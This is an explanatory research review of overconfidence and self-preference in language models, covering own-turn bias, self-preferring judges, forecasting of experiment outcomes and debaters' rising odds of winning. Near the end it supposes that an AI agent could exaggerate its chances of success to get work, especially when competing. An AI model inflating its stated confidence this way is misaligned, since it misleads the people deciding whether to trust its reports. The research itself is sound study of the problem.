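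Part of the bias may be reasonable, because a model that usually picks the right option has some reason to trust an answer in its own turn, and it couldn't know that the researchers had put the answer there. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar gap, of 8 to 20 points, on mathematics problems and other questions without listed options. Calibration was worse there too when the answers appeared as the model's own, so the extra confidence wasn't justified.

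In a debate, a model's own speeches would normally appear in its own turns and its rival's in the user's turns. If the model favors text because it appears in its own turns, the odds it gives itself could rise each round as more of that text accumulates. This can't be the only cause of overestimation, because separate copies of a model also greatly overestimated the chance of success when they judged finished software repairs. Prompting them to look for bugs reduced the overestimation somewhat.

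### Do models favour themselves in comparisons?

Models come closer to competing when they judge their own answers against a rival's. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer questions about long passages and then judge their own answers against other models'. They kept only pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, and only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, but its own answer was the right one in 66% of them. Weaker models often made the opposite mistake, preferring a rival's wrong answer to their own right one.

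DeepSeek-V3's error is overplacement, or rating itself too highly relative to others, but this need not come from favoring an answer because it is its own. A model that still believes its answer will judge it better than a conflicting one, so a model that never changed its mind would pick its own answer in every comparison.

Mahbub and Feng found evidence that models favor their own answers both because they recognize them and because they believe them. Models that could identify an answer as their own were more likely to prefer it wrongly, and replacing two of its words with synonyms reduced the preference. But the preference grew when the model acting as judge first paraphrased the rival's answer, so that both answers were in its own style. With no difference in style between them, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with.

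*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) found no such favouritism. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed 288 changes to machine-learning programs. These three models and two others then predicted how much each change would affect the program's score. Once each model's general optimism and each idea's quality were accounted for, models rated their own ideas only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models did (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). All five models underestimated large changes in score.

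This is good evidence that current models don't simply expect higher scores from their own ideas. It is weaker evidence that they aren't overconfident about those ideas, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of them to lower the score. A model that was too sure its ideas would work as intended would predict scores that were too high for the ideas meant to raise the score and too low for those meant to lower it, and these errors could cancel out. Analysing the two halves separately would check this, and the researchers have released the data.

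Differences between the tasks could also explain the conflicting results. The judges in the first experiment had already committed to an answer, and the rival's answer contradicted it. The forecasters saw a proposed change and its code, but nothing marked the proposal as their own, and they had no competing proposal to reject. Models may therefore favour their own work only when they have already taken a side in a disagreement, as debaters have.

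### Which causes need a rival

Much of the inflation occurs even without an opponent. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked five older models reasoning questions, and the models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 points. People, who were about as accurate as the better models, overestimated theirs by only 4 points. The hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues found also appears without opponents, as do the effects of training, tone and ownership.

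Only competing agents can neglect a rival's strengths or prefer their own answer to a rival's. An agent can exaggerate its chances to get work even without a rival, as long as someone is deciding whether to trust it, but competition strengthens the incentive because a modest agent may lose the job to a bolder one.

A simple experiment could show how much each kind of cause contributes in debates. Researchers could ask each debater, in separate conversations, for its own chance of winning and for its rival's. A model that habitually gives high numbers might answer 75% both times, while one that favours its own side would answer 75% and 25%. Researchers could also show the transcript to a fresh copy of the model and attribute both sides' speeches to strangers. If the copy gave lower odds than the debaters had, taking part must have inflated the debaters' odds. They could then give another copy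 a side to defend, but with speeches that someone else wrote, which would help separate commitment to a side from trust in one's own words.

Debaters' stated odds of winning rose from round to round, which a fixed habit of giving high numbers can't explain. The rise fits better with debaters favouring their own text and becoming committed to the side they defend, since each round adds more of that text and another defence. But Claude Sonnet models also grew more confident while working alone on software repairs, so rising confidence doesn't prove that a rival caused it.
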